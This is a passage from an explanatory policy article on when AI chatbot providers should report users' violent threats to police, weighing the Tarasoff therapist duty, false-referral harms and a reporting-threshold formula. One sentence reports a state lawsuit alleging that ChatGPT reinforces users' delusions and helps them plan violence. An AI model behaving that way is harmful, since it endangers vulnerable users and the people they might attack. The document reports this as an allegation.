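It is unclear whether Article 18 applies to chatbots, as it is with the Act's rules on suspended accounts. The provider stores the user's threatening text, but the user mainly asks for an answer, and the storage may be incidental. A provider that wants to be safe in Europe should probably act as if the article applied, which would mean reporting some cases there that it would not report in the United States.

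Proposals for new duties remain vague. Canada's federal government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices, and later reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to The Logic. Sharma has asked for changes to Canada's Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held responsible for criminal conduct arising from their technology. That would punish companies for their part in a crime but would not set out when to make a report. The courts may act sooner. If a judge or jury finds OpenAI negligent for not making a report, other providers will have to treat similar cases as if they had a duty to report them.

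### Therapists and the duty to warn

The usual model for such a duty comes from psychotherapy. In 1969, a student at the University of California told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

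Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. People often call this the duty to warn, though the court described a broader duty to protect. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Other US states have different rules, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

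The comparison with a therapist has some force, because an AI provider may also be the only one to learn of a threat and can pass on the information with little effort. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes a company that already monitors activity from 800 million weekly users and raises alerts when someone seems to be growing more dangerous. A provider that looks for threats and has staff to assess them can't easily argue that it had no way of knowing about one.

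But a therapist knows the patient, and if he says something alarming, she can ask whether he owns a gun, compare his mood with last month's and judge his tone of voice. OpenAI's reviewers read a transcript written by someone they have never met, who may be drafting a novel or testing what the model will say. They can't ask anything without revealing that they are reading. The Tarasoff court relied on professional standards for predicting violence, and reviewers of chatbot conversations have no such established standards.

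Therapists also have more ways to help than providers do. They can see the patient again the next day, involve the family or arrange hospital treatment. A provider most often uses a ban, which ends its contact with the user. OpenAI has begun to add other options. It can notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress if their accounts are linked, and in April it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact.

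Patients and users also have different expectations of privacy. Therapists commonly explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment. Ian Marlow, a technology executive quoted by Financiarul, said that an interface resembling a conversation can make people forget it is being recorded. A provider could narrow this difference by telling users plainly, before they start, that people may review threats and report them.

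The legal basis differs too. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The Tarasoff ruling made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. It is an open question whether a company has such a relationship with each of several hundred million users. The province's negligence claim will be easier to win if a court finds that OpenAI had such a relationship or contributed to the danger through its product.

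Even if the analogy held completely, it might not settle the Tumbler Ridge case. California's later rule requires a serious threat against an identifiable victim, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the conversations contained such a threat. The Tarasoff case is also a reason not to rely too much on a single call to the police, because they received one and the killing still happened.

### The case for reporting more

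Supporters of a lower threshold argue that providers now miss attacks they could help to prevent. This conclusion depends on several claims, some stronger than others.

Some attackers reveal themselves to a chatbot beforehand, and the Tumbler Ridge case is good evidence of this. But the man who bombed a vehicle in Las Vegas in 2025 had asked ChatGPT only questions that a hobbyist might ask. A lower threshold for telling the police would help in cases like Tumbler Ridge but do little in cases like Las Vegas.

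A report must also contain something the police don't already know. It often could, since people may tell a chatbot things they hide from their families. Even when the police know about someone, recent conversations could show that the danger has increased.

The police must then be able to do something useful. They can visit the person, look for weapons, warn a possible victim or arrange a mental health assessment. Their powers depend on local law, and they can do less if the person has broken no law and refuses to talk. An early report gives them more time, which is a reason not to wait until an attack is imminent.

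Finally, a mistaken report must do much less harm than a missed attack. This is clearly true if the police respond with a quiet conversation and the attack would have killed eight people. It is less clear if a mistaken report leads to weeks in prison and the chance of preventing an attack is small.

### The case for reporting less

Real plans are rare among violent statements, so even careful reviewers will mostly report people who would never have attacked anyone. People discuss violence with ChatGPT because they are writing fiction, following the news or angry with an ex-partner. Lowering the threshold for reporting adds weaker cases, which are less likely to involve a real plan.

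In an invented example, a provider makes 800 referrals a year, about OpenAI's recent pace, and eight of them concern people who would otherwise have attacked. It then lowers its threshold and makes 8,000 more referrals, four of which concern such people. About one in 730 of all the referrals now identifies someone who would have attacked, but only one in 2,000 of the additional referrals does.

Police capacity is a constraint, though a modest one at present. If each of the 8,000 additional reports took ten hours to investigate, they would occupy about 45 officers full time. A large country could spare that many, but a small police force would have more trouble handling ten weak reports in a week. Officers who repeatedly find nothing may also take the next report less seriously, as security staff do with false alarms.

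The harm to people wrongly reported varies far more. The user who threatened Anthropic's chief executive was neither arrested nor charged. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, he spent 54 days in custody for what he typed, and he may not see his son. Even a short visit from armed officers can become dangerous if the person is frightened or mentally ill. A referral also gives the state private conversations, which it may keep long after the provider would have deleted its records.

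The provider can compare these harms with the rule for choosing between blocking and flagging, adapted to referrals. Let *p* be the probability that the person would attack, *H* the harm of an attack, *s* the chance that a report prevents it, and *C* the harm of a mistaken report. Reporting is worthwhile when:

p > C / (C + sH)

Suppose the harm of an attack counts as 10,000 and a correct report has a 20% chance of preventing it. If the harm of a mistaken report counts as 1, because the police only have a short talk with the person, reporting is worthwhile when *p*, the chance that the report is right, exceeds about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The 8,000 additional reports would roughly break even. If a mistaken report counts as 50, because it usually leads to a raid and detention, *p* must exceed about 2.4%. Even the original 800 reports, of which 1% were right, would then do more harm than good.

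These made-up numbers show why the two sides can agree on how rare attackers are and still disagree about the threshold. The right threshold depends heavily on what the police do with a report, which the provider doesn't control. A provider might reasonably report weaker cases where trained mental health workers accompany the police, and require stronger evidence where a report is likely to bring an armed unit.

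### Users who stop talking

Critics of a low threshold also fear that people in distress will stop confiding in chatbots once they know the police may be told. Someone with violent thoughts may find it easier to type them than to say them to a person. Chrissann Ruehle, who teaches about AI at Florida Gulf Coast University, told a local news outlet that people may turn to an AI because they feel a machine won't judge them. If they stop confiding in ChatGPT, it can't direct them to a crisis line, and reviewers won't see the conversations that would have justified a report.

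The argument assumes that these conversations do more good than harm. OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT to calm such users and guide them toward help. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and helps users plan violence. If that is true for some users, they would be safer if they stopped talking to it. There is too little public evidence to say whether the good outweighs the harm, and the balance probably differs between people.

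OpenAI's treatment of self-harm was one way to limit the problem. Users could talk about suicide without being referred to the police, while a threat to other people could lead to a referral. The distinction is harder to draw when someone talks about both suicide and harming others, or about dying in a confrontation with the police. Providers should still keep it where they can, because most people who need to talk about suicide are no danger to anyone else.

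### A workable threshold

Much of the conflict comes from using one threshold to decide both whether to report and how urgently. Imminence is a good reason to telephone the police at once instead of filling in a form, but it shouldn't be required for reporting, since a credible plan for an attack in six months leaves more time to prevent it. OpenAI could therefore drop "imminent" from its threshold without reporting every violent fantasy, as long as it keeps a strict test for credibility.

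The best evidence of a credible plan is usually something the user has done outside the conversation. Buying a gun, visiting the intended place or finding out when a person leaves work would each be stronger evidence than more violent description. A named target also matters, and so does a change from fiction to real people. A user can invent all of these, as the Florida woman may have done with her gun, but a reviewer can't safely assume they are invented.

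When the evidence falls just short of justifying a report to the police, a ban alone may be the worst response to a danger that is developing slowly, because the provider can no longer see what the person is asking the model. The provider could instead leave the account open for a short time, have the model refuse any dangerous help and have a reviewer read the conversations that follow. This needs a deadline and a second reviewer, or it turns into indefinite surveillance of someone against whom the provider has no case. If the provider is worried enough to ban someone for apparent preparations to kill, it should either tell the police or record in writing why it did not.

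A referral should include enough of the exchange for the police to judge it. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. The objection is fair whether or not the accusation is true, because a message can mean something different if the model had just proposed a story or asked a leading question. The referral should also distinguish what the reviewer knows from what they are guessing, and leave out unrelated private matters. The provider should preserve the full conversation so that a court can examine it later.

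The report must then reach someone who can act on it. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that the warning about the farmer passed from OpenAI to the FBI, then to Brazil's justice ministry, and then to the state police. Each step can add hours or days. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada would remove some of these steps, and other providers could arrange similar contacts before they need them.
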